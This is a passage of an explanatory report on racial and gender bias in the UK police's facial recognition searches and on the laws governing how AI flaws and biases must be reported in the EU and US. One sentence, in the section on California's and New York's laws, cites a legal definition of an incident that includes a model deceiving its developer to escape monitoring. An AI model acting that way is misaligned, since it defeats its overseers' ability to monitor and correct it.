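NPL did not investigate why the algorithm made more mistakes with some groups, so its results can't show whether unrepresentative training data was the cause.

### From the first warning to the inspection

The public learned about the early events from *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey. They saw internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the body that coordinates policing nationally. The 2024 dates in this table come from their account of those documents, and most of the other dates come from official publications.

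| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Home Office upgrades the database's search algorithm |
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives for women than for men |
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions independent testing |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn that NPL has found bias, and the NPCC orders a higher threshold |
| October 2024 | The NPCC reverses the order after forces complain |
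| October 2025 | NPL completes its reports on the old algorithm and a replacement |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| December 4, 2025 | The Home Office publishes both reports |
| March 19, 2026 | A parliamentary committee asks whether police still use the old algorithm |
| November 11, 2026 | The police inspectorate publishes its findings |

### Why the police went back to the lower threshold

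Raising the threshold was an emergency repair that needed no new software and took effect at once, and the NPCC's documents acknowledged that it greatly reduced the bias. But it cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 10,500 fewer searches returning a possible match each month. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the NPCC restored the lower threshold.

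Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that false matches waste police time and harm the people misidentified. The Home Office replied that the technology helps police catch serious offenders and that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it.

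The police had a serious reason to want more leads, since a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads they lost, because some of the missing candidates were the right people and others were strangers whom the higher threshold was meant to exclude. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only 1.6% of correct matches and cut false positives for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. Police would surely lose more correct matches with blurred pictures, because a poor picture of the right person gets a lower score. They could have measured this loss by rerunning searches from solved cases at both settings and counting how often the offender disappeared from the list.

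Police also had options between the two settings. For example, they could have kept the lower threshold for murders and missing children and used the higher one for shoplifting.

The companies in *Gender Shades* had an easier decision than the police. Their repairs made the products much more accurate for darker-skinned women with very little loss of accuracy for other groups, so they could sell the result as an improvement. Face++'s error rate on darker-skinned men rose only from 0.7% to 1.3%. The police were adjusting a single setting on an algorithm they could not change, and every reduction in false matches meant losing some true ones.

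A newer version of the software might have offered a better trade-off. Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time NPL's findings came out, and its marketing manager, Elke Oberg, told Biometric Update that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. NPL tested only version 5.5, so this is the company's own assessment.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using in December 2025. But the Home Office had written that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting used by police". In NPL's figures, the software reaches that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or below, where the false positive rate for Black women is at least 9.9%. The bias therefore appears to have arisen in ordinary police use, and the Home Office's description of it as arising in "a limited set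 of circumstances" seems too mild.

### Publication after fifteen months

Buolamwini and Gebru decided when to publish their results. The Home Office, which had commissioned NPL's tests, published nothing for about 15 months after police chiefs learned of the bias.

Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said on December 5 in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that even her office, the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the previous week. She called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarification. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight requires timely publication of research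 like this.

The Home Office said it had acted on the findings. It had bought a new algorithm, the police had reissued training and guidance, and ministers had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It also argued that manual checks had always protected people from false matches, including before NPL's report.

As with IBM, publicity accounts for only some of what followed. The Home Office had chosen a replacement, and NPL had tested it, before the public knew about the problem. But the regulator's questions, the committee's letters and the inspection came only after publication. The Home Office announced the inspection on the same day as the results. Outsiders could also have examined the NPCC's decision in October 2024 if they had known about it.

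### The replacement algorithm

The new algorithm comes from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it with the same volunteers. The algorithm uses a different scoring scale, on which strangers scored at most 3,051 and the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981. With any threshold between those two scores, the software found the right person every time and never returned a stranger, so the error rate was zero for every group.

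A perfect score could mean that the test was too easy. The results at a deliberately lower threshold are more informative because they show how the two algorithms compare when both make mistakes.

| | Old algorithm, threshold 0.80 | Replacement, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person returned | 99.0% | 100% |
| False positives, all | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
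| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

The replacement algorithm produced roughly the same number of false positives overall but spread them much more evenly, and NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups at that threshold. This is good evidence that the algorithm itself is fairer and that the better results are not due only to a well-chosen threshold.

The test result is weaker evidence that the replacement will make no false matches in use. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and even with no false matches among 60 people, the true rate for that group could still be as high as about 5% (3/60). The test also used the same clear pictures and the same small database as before. At very high thresholds, the new algorithm's rate of correct matches also differed between groups. When the overall rate was 95%, it correctly matched 95.3% of Black men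 but 90.2% of Black women.

Much therefore depends on the setting police choose. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test promises recommended settings based on NPL's results and other evidence, along with monitoring of the service in use. But it leaves later changes to the police "as a matter of operational policy". If the new threshold also produces too few leads from blurred pictures, forces may again ask for a lower one. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police would have to stay within the range where NPL found no bias.

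### Whether human checks caught the errors

The Home Office defended the old algorithm mainly by pointing to the people who check its results, but NPL did not test those people. The software returns false candidates because it rates their faces as similar to the one in the picture, so an operator may find the resemblance convincing too.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services examined how police handled the results of retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the kind of search that the database offers. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators did not look for enough other evidence before acting on a possible match. In a small number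 of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that police had kept custody images they should have deleted. People in those custody images are exposed to false matches when they should no longer be in the database.

Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called it alarming that officers treated a probability score as evidence, and said this made wrongful arrests much more likely. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the NPCC, said the police were committed to responsible use and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". The inspectors asked for clearer law, stronger national standards and better oversight, but did not recommend abandoning the technology.

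Their findings weaken the Home Office's argument but do not show how often the checks fail. According to the NPCC's documents, by November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a face search of the PND. That is not very reassuring, because police do not always record their searches, and people who never learn that the software picked them out have no reason to complain. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights cited allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors, including an Asian man arrested for a burglary 100 miles away. Some of these cases may not have involved the PND. The committee asked the Home Office how it tracked such arrests and how many there had been.

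The ICO's audits in 2026 also found more to fix in searches of stored pictures than in live camera systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* lists senior oversight, record keeping and checks for accuracy and bias among the areas needing urgent attention. The government plans a new law and an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

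### Is the old algorithm still in use?

Police probably still used the old algorithm for most national searches well into 2026. They were still using it when the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, and the replacement was due for operational testing early the next year. In February 2026 Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that forces would pilot the new algorithm. The committee took this to mean that police outside the pilot still had the old one. In its letter of March 19, it asked the Home Secretary to confirm this and give a date for the full changeover.

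The inspectorate's findings in November also suggest that the software in use was the old algorithm. Inspectors said it was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which matches NPL's results for Cognitec much better than those for Idemia. CaraComp, citing the inspectors, reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the NPCC briefly raised the threshold in 2024, and 14% while the higher threshold applied. The two sets of figures may not count searches in the same way, but nothing in them suggests that police had returned to a stricter threshold.

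An inspection published in November covers searches from earlier months, so forces could have switched to the new algorithm since then. The Home Office had expected it to come into use during 2026, but there is no confirmation that it has replaced the old one nationally.

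## What does the law require when a flaw or bias is reported?

What a company must do about a report depends on the kind of flaw, what the system does and where people use it. The law can impose four different duties, and a company may owe one without owing the others:

- to accept reports, by giving people somewhere to send them
- to investigate the problem and correct it
- to notify a public authority
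- to answer the person affected

The clinics' clearest legal duties concern the leaked record, and they come from privacy laws older than AI assistants. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organization must also tell the people affected. US health privacy rules give clinics up to 60 days to tell patients. The man who stammers may be able to rely on disability law, which in the US requires clinics to make reasonable changes for disabled patients. But the clinics have no deadline for answering his letter and don't have to report it to an authority.

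### The EU's voluntary checklist

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, addresses the first duty. It includes a question about whether an organization has a process for third parties to report potential vulnerabilities, risks or biases. Such a process would suit the caller better than any of the bounties, because it treats bias as seriously as a security hole. However, the list is a voluntary self-assessment, and answering "no" has no legal consequences.

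The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no equally direct requirement. Developers of high-risk systems must give a contact address and have procedures for communicating with customers and "other interested parties". Public bodies and some private ones must also describe their complaint mechanisms before using certain systems. A developer could meet these requirements without offering a form for reporting bias.

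### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either part of regulated products, such as medical devices, or have sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and policing. The clinics' booking assistant is probably not high-risk, because it neither decides who is entitled to care nor sorts emergency calls. The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that markets a system under its own name, usually the developer.

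Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current text of Article 10, which requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be "sufficiently representative" for its purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on and reflect the place and setting of use. The Act sets no minimum number of examples and no maximum gap in errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent or reduce them.

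Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep collecting and analyzing data on how a system performs after it goes on sale. A developer who has reason to think the system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A deployer who has reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the developer and the authorities, and stop using the system.

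Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale. The deadlines start when the developer or deployer learns of the incident.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |
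| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning unlawful harm to people across several EU countries | 2 days |

The developer must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could hide the cause. This could conflict with the usual practice of stopping the harm first, since retraining a model may destroy evidence of what went wrong. Switching the system off or sending its cases to a person would stop the harm without destroying that evidence.

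Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act to complain to the authority, even if the problem did not affect them. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not require it to issue a decision or reply.

If a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to have the deployer explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation covers one decision, so it would not usually reveal that the system rejects one group more often than another. Public bodies that enforce equality law have a better chance of finding this out because they can obtain a company's documents through the market surveillance authority and, if those are not enough, ask that authority to organize a technical test.

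### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

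Companies probably don't have to report incidents involving the sensitive uses until December 2, 2027, the start date that Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Articles 73 and 86 have applied since August 2, 2026, because they are outside the postponed part of the Act. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the postponed part contains the rules that define those systems, along with most duties for their developers and deployers. The same reasoning would delay the right to an explanation, though older guides, such as the Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), still give August 2026 for that right. People can already complain under Article 85 about breaches of the rules that are in effect, such as the bans on certain uses of AI.

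Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. A hiring tool first sold before December 2, 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. A tool intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. The exemption could discourage repairs, because retraining an old model to remove a bias might count as a significant change and make the tool subject to all the high-risk rules.

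### Using sensitive data to test for bias

Testing for bias often requires data that companies are not normally allowed to use. The GDPR tightly restricts "special categories" of personal data, which include race, religion, sexual orientation and health. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to developers of other AI systems and models, without postponing it.

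The clinics could therefore use health data to find out whether their assistant fails people who stammer, but only under strict conditions:

- The test must be strictly necessary, and the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be unable to do the job.
- The clinics must secure the data, limit who can see it and record why they needed it.
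- They may not pass it to other parties.
- They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends.

These conditions protect patients but make repairs harder. The clinics could tell the developer that the assistant hangs up on 15% of callers who stammer, but apparently could not share those callers' records. The clinics would also have to delete the data after the repair, even though they should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Recruiting volunteers would avoid many of these difficulties, because explicit consent is a separate legal basis for using health data.

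Article 4a does not cover outside researchers. Its new part does not create a duty to look for bias, so a deployer can still avoid learning about bias by not testing for it.

### Security flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security, to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

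A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of it. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

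A researcher's good-faith proof that an attack works does not trigger the 24-hour deadline, because nobody has used the attack maliciously. The report on EchoLeak, for instance, would not have triggered it. This law largely excludes software that runs entirely as a hosted service, but it covers remote processing that a product needs to work.

From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must also have a policy on coordinated disclosure, provide an address for reporting vulnerabilities, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. This will make much of the security industry's voluntary practice mandatory. People who find a bias may still have no legally required place to report it.

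### Catastrophic risks in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must report | All frontier developers | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
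| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can the public report? | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who work on safety and report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an internal channel for anonymous reports.

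New York's amended law largely follows California's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event. Two are death or injury after the theft of a model's weights or after a loss of control over the model. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The last is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

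These laws would not apply to the leaked record, the dropped calls, or most jailbreaks. A member of the public could write to the California office about a biased model, but the developer would not have to report the bias.

### Colorado's retreat on algorithmic discrimination

In 2024, Colorado passed a much broader law on bias. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required annual impact assessments and notice to the state's attorney general when discrimination was found, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Critics argued that it would stifle innovation, and the state replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according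 to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs. It focuses on notice, record keeping and human review, and drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation first.

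Discrimination remains illegal under older laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that courts can divide liability between developer and deployer by relative fault. The companies cannot shift that liability by contract. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests this may push them to keep doing the assessments the state no longer requires. That is plausible for a large software company with many customers, but less so for a small employer that doesn't expect anyone to sue.

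### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long required companies to report problems with medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers must keep a system for handling complaints and document their reasons if they decide not to investigate one. They have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. If urgent action is necessary to protect public health, they have five working days.

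Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries usually to the manufacturer alone. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily. A model that misses a skin cancer could trigger a report if the delay seriously harms the patient. A higher error rate on dark skin would not trigger one by itself, unless it amounted to a dangerous malfunction.

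The FDA normally requires a new review for a significant change to a device, which could discourage a company from retraining a biased model. To avoid repeated reviews, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without another application. For example, a plan could let a company retrain a skin model on new photographs of dark skin as long as accuracy does not fall for any group.

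None of this would apply to the clinics' assistant, because the US legal definition of a medical device excludes software that only manages appointments.

### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen job applications, and a 58-year-old woman complains after an instant rejection. The employer compares 1,000 applicants under 40 with 1,000 similarly qualified applicants aged 40 or over. The tool advanced 400 of the younger group and 250 of the older group, a gap of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 19). Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but the employer may still try to show that the tool's criteria are justified.

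If the employer is in the EU, the legal requirements depend largely on when the tool first went on sale. In December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. The applicant can rely on EU law against age discrimination in employment, and on the GDPR if the tool made the decision without real human involvement. The employer can test for age bias without using the AI Act's Article 4a, because age is not a special category of data.

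If the tool enters the market after December 2, 2027, the employer should stop using it and alert the developer and the authority. The developer must investigate and correct the problem. It must also report a serious incident within 15 days if the gap in rejection rates breaks discrimination law, or within two days if the same unlawful practice harms applicants in at least three EU countries. But such a gap does not automatically break the law, so a developer could argue that it had nothing to report until a court ruled.

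In the United States, federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination but does not require employers to report that a hiring tool disadvantages them. Courts have disagreed about whether rejected applicants, as opposed to employees, can sue when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages older people. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to bring a collective case over screening software made by Workday. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring tools, but the audits cover race and sex, not age.

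The table assumes that the applicant's complaint is accurate.

| Law | Accept her report | Investigate and correct | Notify an authority | Answer her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, tool first sold after December 2, 2027 | The authority must | Yes | Yes, if the gap is unlawful | Yes, with an explanation of the decision |
| EU AI Act, older tool with an unchanged design | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado, from January 1, 2027 | No | No general duty, but possible liability | No | Yes, with a notice and human review |
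| Cyber Resilience Act | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |
| FDA device rules | No | No | No | No |

The empty rows may be reasonable, since a law on cyberattacks or biological weapons need not cover hiring. But a job applicant in most of the United States has no AI-specific right to an answer, and suing to find out whether a tool rejected other people like her is expensive.

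### Should reporting be compulsory?

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft reporting guidance, lists the aims of compulsory reports: early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. Voluntary systems have a poor record on early detection. For example, Britain's data protection regulator learned of the bias in police face searches more than a year after police chiefs did, and a compulsory report would have reached it sooner.

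The main objection is the burden on companies, which was a reason for the EU's delay and Colorado's repeal. Most of the cost comes from assessments and documentation that companies must prepare for every system, even if nothing goes wrong. An incident report costs much less, and a company with no serious incidents files none. Colorado dropped both requirements, but lawmakers could cut the paperwork and keep incident reports.

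Over-reporting is a more serious problem. Suppose filing a report costs a company $5,000 and failing to file a required one leads to a $1 million fine. A company that considers only these costs will report anything with more than a 1-in-200 chance of requiring a report. The authority could then be overwhelmed with reports, as the bug bounties were. Limiting the duty to severe events, as Gailmard and colleagues recommend, would reduce the number of reports but leave out most bias.

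The law also limits what the public can learn from these reports. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries. This secrecy makes sense for an unrepaired security hole, but much less for bias, since attackers can't exploit an unequal error rate. Compulsory reports do not have to be secret, since the FDA publishes individual reports about medical devices with patients' identities removed.

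A duty to report only what a company knows can also discourage it from checking for bias. An employer that compares results for older and younger applicants creates evidence for a lawsuit, and it has no gap to report if it never makes the comparison. For bias, it would be better to require companies to test regularly, break down the results by group, and report gaps above a set size. The duty would then start on a fixed date, without waiting for a rejected applicant to work out what had happened.
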